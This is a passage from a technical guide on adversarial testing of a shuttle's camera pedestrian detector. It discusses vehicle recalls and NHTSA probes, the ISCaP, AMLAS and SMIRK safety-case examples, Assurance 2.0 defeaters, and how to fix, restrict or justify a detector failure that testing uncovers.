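| Comparison between simulator and track | Guide new tests, after the developer repeats a sample of it |

The random recordings can become unrepresentative when the planner changes. For example, if a new planner keeps the shuttle further from parked vans, the camera will see people from different angles and distances than in the old recordings.

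Repairs to vehicles in service show why the developer has to test whether a fix worked. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because some of its vehicles stopped for a school bus but moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration [NHTSA], *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The whole fleet had received the updated software by then. In November 2026, NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as finding that most incidents occurred after the remedy date.

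That shows that installing an update on every vehicle is not evidence that the problem has gone. It doesn't show that the update made no difference. The fleet kept driving for about a year afterwards, and without the distances driven or the number of buses encountered, nobody can compare the incident rates before and after.

Waymo also issued more than one recall over closed freeway lanes. In June 2026, it recalled 3,871 driving systems because the software might let a vehicle enter a closed construction zone and keep driving. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that vehicles had driven past ramp-closure signs. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that another recall over closed freeway lanes followed in November and, together with the recall about police signals, covered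 all 4,488 of the company's vehicles. The second recall doesn't prove that the first repair failed, because similar incidents can have different causes. Waymo stopped driving on US freeways while it worked on the new remedy.

### What investigations of vehicles in service add

The most relevant investigation for camera-based perception concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that could lead the agency to seek a recall. By then, NHTSA had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal.

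NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes concerns about glare and airborne obscurants such as dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

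Fog and low sun were also the worst conditions in the stop-sign tests by Vassilev and colleagues. But NHTSA is mainly asking whether FSD detects when its cameras' view has become too poor and warns the driver in time, which a search for missed pedestrians does not test. The shuttle has no driver to warn, so the equivalent test would be to thicken artificial fog until the detector starts missing people and check whether the shuttle had already slowed down or stopped.

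Tesla began developing an update to its system for detecting poor visibility in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes.

NHTSA has not stated a cause and still calls the failure an alleged defect. In July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asked Tesla for its tests in reduced visibility, comparisons between software versions, and its definition of "regressions". It also asked for the distance driven each month with FSD and other driving modes, which is needed to calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes. Tesla's answer was due on 12 August. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls,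 still hitting police cars*, which runs to October 2026, lists the investigation at 3,203,754 vehicles and shows no resulting recall.

NHTSA's summary and letter do not establish whether Tesla's tests had shown, before the crashes, that its system could fail to detect when glare impaired a camera. Tesla at least knew that a camera's view could deteriorate, because it had built a system to detect poor visibility when it moved to cameras alone in 2021. It also gave NHTSA a document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. In the letter, NHTSA asks for the test records behind that document.

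Field data can also suggest that a problem is less serious than it first appeared. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the investigation because it had found little hazard to drivers from the braking.

Zoox's recall, which Campbell (2026) reported in July in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, is one of the more direct recent examples of a perception problem. The chronologies of two other recalls start with vehicles in service. The one in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) starts with a Waymo incident on a flooded road. The one in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V165* (2026), which covers a Ford camera-processing module that kept resetting, starts with a problem in certain vehicles and a rise in warranty claims.

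Ford's case was a malfunction, not a misread image, but it shows how hard it can be to reproduce a field failure. Engineers who already knew about the problem could not trigger it consistently in simulation or road tests. WardsAuto, a trade publication, quotes their finding that it "required a very specific environment surrounding the vehicle". A disproportionate share of incidents involved hire-fleet vehicles in cities.

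Recalls mostly involve failures that testing missed or that developers did not fix, because no recall follows when testers expose a dangerous condition and the developer repairs it. Such cases therefore don't show that testing before release rarely works. Estimating how much testing catches would also require records of the failures found before release, which companies seldom publish. The shuttle's developer has records of failures from both before and after release. For each failure on the loop, it can check whether any earlier test included the condition, which version the testers used, and whether they ran it in a simulator or in front of the camera.

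## How adversarial test results fit into a safety case

The shuttle's developer now has failures from the simulator, the test track and the loop, records of searches that found nothing, and a random sample of ordinary encounters. A safety case has to connect all of this to a claim about the vehicle. *The missing link* describes an earlier template for autonomous systems that doesn't make this connection. The template's sample claims include that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. The template doesn't explain how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

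### From missed frames to crashes

*The missing link* fills this gap with a pattern called ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception). It starts with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by perception errors and divides that limit among the hazardous situations that engineers have identified for the whole vehicle. For each situation,

contribution to crash risk = how often the situation occurs × chance of a dangerous run of errors in it × chance that such a run causes a crash

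The total is the sum of these contributions plus an allowance for situations nobody has listed. The developer then splits the chance of a dangerous run of errors by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain or low sun. After retraining the detector, the developer has to measure the error rates again but can keep most of the argument.

The worked example uses a lidar detector and covers only a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. In the worst case, braking has to lapse for five frames to cause a crash. The tracker drops an object only after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames.

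| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on that rate, with 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting limit on the chance of 14 or more misses | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

The limit is about one dangerous run in 10,000 approaches, after weighting the two kinds of scene by how common they are. The example assumes one approach every 500 metres, which makes the limit one crash per 5,000 kilometres. This upper limit rests on cautious assumptions, including that every dangerous run ends in a crash. Crowded scenes account for nearly nine-tenths of it because 67 frames leave so much uncertainty, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in those scenes. Testing more crowded scenes might lower the limit without any change to the detector.

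The calculation also assumes that a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next frame more likely. *The missing link* acknowledges that this is wrong for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were missed in every frame, dangerous runs would be at least ten times as common as the calculated limit. An average over 1,479 frames would hardly reveal the problem, but a tester who parked a car under a tarpaulin in front of the vehicle might find it in one run. Adversarial tests can challenge the assumptions in such a calculation, including its lists of situations and conditions, but can't supply its error rates.

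### AMLAS and the log of known errors

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building the part of the safety case that covers the trained component. In six stages, the developer defines what the component must do for the vehicle's safety, turns this into requirements that a network can be tested against, prepares the data, trains the model, verifies it and deploys it. Each stage ends with a written argument based on a standard pattern. AMLAS takes the vehicle's safety requirements as given, so even a perfect AMLAS case for the detector will not reveal that the shuttle's speed is too high for someone who steps out 9 metres ahead.

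Adversarial results can enter the safety case at the verification stage. People sufficiently independent of the development team test the model on data the developers have not seen. This data should include borderline cases and cases known to be difficult. In one example in the guidance, a network that predicts stopping distances is safe at every tested value except three. The testers may then need more data around those three values to determine exactly when the network becomes unsafe.

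The results are also useful at deployment, where AMLAS requires an "erroneous behaviour log". The log lists the component's predicted wrong outputs so that engineers can design the vehicle to stay acceptably safe despite them. For example, a tracker can compensate for a few missed frames. For the shuttle, failures that retraining can't fix would go into this log as conditions that the rest of the vehicle has to handle.

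### SMIRK, a complete public example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applied all six stages to SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK's design follows PeVi, the pedestrian warning system in the two-simulator experiment. When its radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a camera-based detector decides whether the object is a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks whether the image resembles the training data and blocks braking if it doesn't. The cage is meant to prevent ghost braking, or sudden braking for something that isn't a person.

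The team limited the ODD to rural single-lane roads in clear daytime weather, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on three human figures that were not in the training data.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Detect at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss no more than 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
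| Produce false detections in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Miss a pedestrian twice or more in no more than 1% of five-frame sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The independent verification concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement allows repeated misses in 1 per cent of sequences, while the test results use a limit of 3 per cent. The complete system had repeated misses in 2.3 per cent of sequences, so it met the 3 per cent limit but not the written requirement.

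The cage also works much worse for one of the three pedestrian figures. Within 50 metres, it raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 165 to 2,927. In the published breakdown, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses involved the only adult male figure, a construction worker. The training images showed only people in casual or business clothes. If the three figures appeared equally often, SMIRK missed the construction worker in 8 to 9 per cent of images within 50 metres, although its average miss rate is well below the 7 per cent limit. The cage also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so one wrong rejection can prevent braking for the rest of an encounter. The paper's discussion of errors focuses on partly visible pedestrians and distant children rather than the construction worker. A tester looking for pedestrians unlike the training figures might have tried work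 clothes early on.

The team also ran the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios chosen by pairwise testing. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, which counted as a pass, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and braking hardly reduced its speed. SMIRK correctly did not brake in 13 other scenarios, which used simple shapes such as cones and cubes instead of pedestrians. Even if the 25 pedestrian scenarios had been a random sample, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that SMIRK brakes in at least 89 per cent of such scenarios.

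Borg and colleagues based the case on fixed grids of tests, which they consider a necessary starting point, and suggest adding search methods to find weaknesses. They acknowledge that the simulated scenes barely varied apart from moving clouds, that every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The case is still unusually useful because it includes enough data for outsiders to find the problems with the limit and the construction worker.

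### Why a test result deserves confidence

An assessor needs a reason to believe that the tests behind a result can support the claim. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, express this as an implication that the developer has to justify:

test result on the sample > target ⇒ probability of meeting the requirement in use > required probability

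The justification for using adversarial test results in a safety case can be broken into four questions. Could these tests find the faults that matter? Does the measured quantity correspond to performance in use? Does the sample represent the inputs the system will meet? Can the result be extended to untested inputs, even when nobody knows what might cause a failure there?

Burton and colleagues applied the questions to a method that exhaustively searches small regions around chosen images for changes that fool a network. The method deals well with the faults it is designed to find, and its results are sound within each region. But the results depend heavily on the chosen images, and it is unclear how they relate to overall performance or how to extend them to other inputs. Ordinary test sets are more realistic but can miss systematic weaknesses and rare cases. Burton and colleagues concluded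 that the existing methods provide evidence of only limited value and that developers need to combine them.

Their own experiment shows how examining the inside of a network can guide testing. They trained a pedestrian detector on street photographs and looked for parts of the network that respond to the lower half of the body. One such part was active for 85 per cent of detected pedestrians, but for only 5 per cent after the team masked the pedestrians' lower halves. A test set that includes partly hidden people gives a miss rate but doesn't show this dependence on the lower body. Testers who know about it can have someone step out from behind a pram or a parked car.

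If the shuttle's 200 hours of testing produced no failure, the planted weaknesses would help answer the first question, because they measure how well the testing detects weaknesses. The other three questions would remain unanswered.

### Adversarial testing as a search for defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it. A pedestrian the detector never reports is a defeater for the claim that the shuttle detects everyone in its path. The fact that every test took place on cloudy days is a defeater for the argument that the results also apply to sunny days.

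Traditional safety cases argue only in favour of the claim, and people have to judge how good the argument is. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, point out that this judgement is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which introduced their approach, tries to reduce this bias by having people look for defeaters and build counter-cases.

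Adversarial testing suits this role because every failing input is a possible defeater. On this view, a search that finds nothing mainly shows which doubts people investigated and how thoroughly. The opposing view is that such a search is positive evidence of safety, and that the evidence gets stronger as the search gets harder. The MITRE researchers who attacked the stop-sign planner took the second view when they related assurance to the difficulty of finding a counterexample.

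Search difficulty can be positive evidence in two situations. If the developer has measured detection power for a particular kind of weakness, a search that finds nothing makes that weakness less likely by an amount the developer can calculate. If the claim is about attackers, it may need to state the difficulty directly. For the rucksack sticker, the developer might claim that an attacker using a given method needs more than 10,000 attempts to find a pattern that works.

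Neither situation supports a claim about how often the detector fails in ordinary traffic, as the detector with the railway-bridge problem showed. The safer default is therefore to treat adversarial testing as a search for defeaters. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses confidence from several perspectives, including logical soundness and probability, so a case can also include detection power if the developer has measured it.

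### An argument for the shuttle

Suppose the developer wants to carry passengers without a safety driver. The top claim is that, on the loop and within the ODD, the autumn version misses or reports too late fewer than one in 10,000 pedestrians in the shuttle's path. Several smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below the limit | 30,000 random encounters without a failure, collected in 75 days with safety drivers | Those 75 days resemble the rest of the year | The sample contains no summer light |
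| The search for weaknesses was competent | 200 hours by five testers, who together found eight of ten planted weaknesses | Real weaknesses are about as easy to find | The same testers find only three of ten old service failures |
| The developer has dealt with every known failure | A record for each failure, with tests of each repair | Repairs caused no new failures | The new version misses people whom the old one detected |
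| The shuttle slows or stops when its camera can't see well enough | Tests in which staff gradually thicken artificial fog | The monitor reacts before the detector starts missing people | Glare hides a pedestrian but leaves the average brightness normal |

Only the random encounters directly support the claimed rate. The adversarial results support the claims about the search and about known failures, and they also provide most of the defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the safety case.

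The developer also has to connect the top claim to harm, as *The missing link* does. If one failure in 20 injures someone, a limit of one failure in 10,000 encounters allows one injury in 200,000 encounters. The fleet has 400 encounters a day, so the evidence does not rule out an injury every 500 days. The true injury rate may be far lower, but few towns would accept that limit. Lowering the limit tenfold with driving evidence alone would take 300,000 failure-free encounters, or about two years.

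A second sensor could reduce it sooner. Suppose the developer adds a laser scanner that stops the shuttle for any solid object in its path. The benefit depends on how often the scanner fails when the camera does. The developer restages on the track 40 of the scenes in which the camera failed adversarial tests, and the scanner stops the shuttle every time. If the 40 scenes were a random sample of camera failures, the scanner would miss fewer than 7.2 per cent of such failures, with 95 per cent confidence. The limit would then be one injury in about 19 years. But testers chose the scenes, and all 40 may be easy for a laser. The person with the tall mirror should be among the next tests, because a mirror can also deflect a laser beam. The developer must also count how often the scanner stops the shuttle for a drifting leaf while passengers are standing.

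Runtime monitoring can cover conditions that a test campaign missed, as long as the monitor works. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car whose pedestrian detector is only meant for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control to a human driver when it gets too dark. A monitor also needs adversarial tests of its own. SMIRK's cage, for example, prevented ghost braking partly by rejecting a construction worker.

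### Fix, restrict or justify

Suppose a tester now finds that the autumn version misses people in pale clothes just after the railway bridge. About one encounter in 100,000 is of this kind, so the 30,000 random encounters had a 74 per cent chance of containing none. The finding doesn't contradict the claimed failure rate, but the claim that the developer has dealt with every known failure is false until someone decides what to do about the new one.

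*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns the misuse of general-purpose AI, explains that under Assurance 2.0 a developer must defeat or mitigate a defeater, or accept it as a residual risk. If an input makes the system fail, the developer must therefore fix the system, restrict its use or justify accepting the failure.

To fix the failure, the developer could retrain the detector or change how quickly the camera adjusts to light. Either repair needs regression tests, including variants in other patches of shade. The developer can replay the 30,000 recorded encounters through a retrained detector, but can't use them to test a change to the camera's exposure control, because the adjusted camera would have recorded different images.

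**Restrict.** The shuttle could slow from 25 to 15 km/h after the bridge. At 25 km/h, it can avoid someone 12 metres ahead only if the detector reports them within 0.66 seconds. At 15 km/h, the detector has 2.1 seconds, and the camera needs only one second to adjust. The detector would still miss its 0.3-second requirement, so the developer should write a separate requirement for that stretch and check that the shuttle slows down every time. The testers should also look for other places where the shuttle leaves deep shade.

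The developer could **justify** the failure by arguing that it is rare enough to accept. If it happens once in 100,000 encounters, it would occur every 250 days, and if one failure in 20 causes an injury, someone would be hurt about every 14 years. It uses a tenth of the permitted failure rate, so the developer could accept at most ten failures this frequent, even if the detector had no others. This estimate also requires knowing how often people in pale clothes cross there. At the bridge, slowing down has so few drawbacks that accepting the failure would be hard to defend. A 0.35-second delay that still lets the shuttle stop two metres short would be easier to justify.

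*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to set numerical thresholds. The shuttle's developer should therefore set its threshold for accepting a failure before the search begins, when nobody knows which failures it will need to accept. After deciding on a failure, the developer should keep its entry in the safety case, with the reasons and the software version, so that later reviewers can reopen the decision if traffic or the detector changes.

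### What standards and regulators ask for

| Document | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Tests of known hazardous scenarios, a search for unknown ones, and an assessment of the remaining risk | Published international standard; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | An argument, with evidence, that AI components in road vehicles are acceptably safe | Publicly available specification, which ranks below a full ISO standard; voluntary |
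| UL 4600 | A safety case for the autonomous product, including at least false negative and false positive rates for perception | Published standard; voluntary |
| UN rules for automated driving | In the draft, claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk | Adopted on 24 June 2026; due to take effect in January 2027 |

Adversarial testing fits most clearly into ISO 21448, where it helps developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios. According to Borg and colleagues' summary of the process, developers must also estimate how likely the system is to meet a hazardous scenario that is still unknown. That estimate needs evidence about how often such scenarios occur.

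According to Borg and colleagues, standards of this kind leave each organisation to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. A developer therefore can't justify 200 hours of testing just by citing a standard. These arguments will carry more legal weight in countries that apply the UN rules.

### What developers publish

Some developers have published the structure of their safety cases, but a structure alone gives outsiders little to check. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, released the first version of its framework in 2021. It breaks the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe into many smaller claims. *The missing link* found that these stay at a high level and don't address individual components. One of the most detailed is "The systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design". A reader can't tell from such a claim whether anyone tested the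 camera system at sunset, or what the results were.

A developer could publish much more without revealing the details needed to attack its vehicles, such as the sticker pattern. For each software version, it could report how many kinds of failure it found, how many it fixed, restricted or justified, and what share of planted weaknesses its testers found.

### Driving models without a list of objects

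All these arguments depend on the detector producing a list of objects that testers can compare with the scene. An end-to-end model turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands, so it may not produce such a list. If it fails to brake for a pedestrian, testers can't easily tell whether it failed to recognise her or recognised her but responded wrongly.

For the ISCaP calculation, the developer can no longer measure the chance of a dangerous run of perception errors separately, and must instead measure how often each situation leads to a crash with the whole model in control. Testers can still stage the sunset crossing and record whether the shuttle stops, much as Lambertenghi and colleagues counted completed drives for a network that steers directly from images. But replaying recorded drives isn't enough, because the recordings don't respond to the model's steering and braking,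 so testers need a simulator or a track.

Developers can train such a model to report pedestrians as an additional output, but the part that controls the brakes may not use the same information. To check, testers could look for scenes in which the pedestrian output and the braking don't match. If the model reports a pedestrian and drives on, or brakes for someone it doesn't report, a low miss rate on the additional output is weak evidence that the model will brake for pedestrians.

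The developer could also install a separate pedestrian detector that can apply the brakes whatever the driving model does. The developer can then build a conventional perception case for that detector and use the driving model's failures to test it. The case would cover only hazards that braking for a pedestrian can prevent. If the model swerves towards someone on the pavement, the detector may react too late, so testers would still have to search for scenes that make the model swerve.
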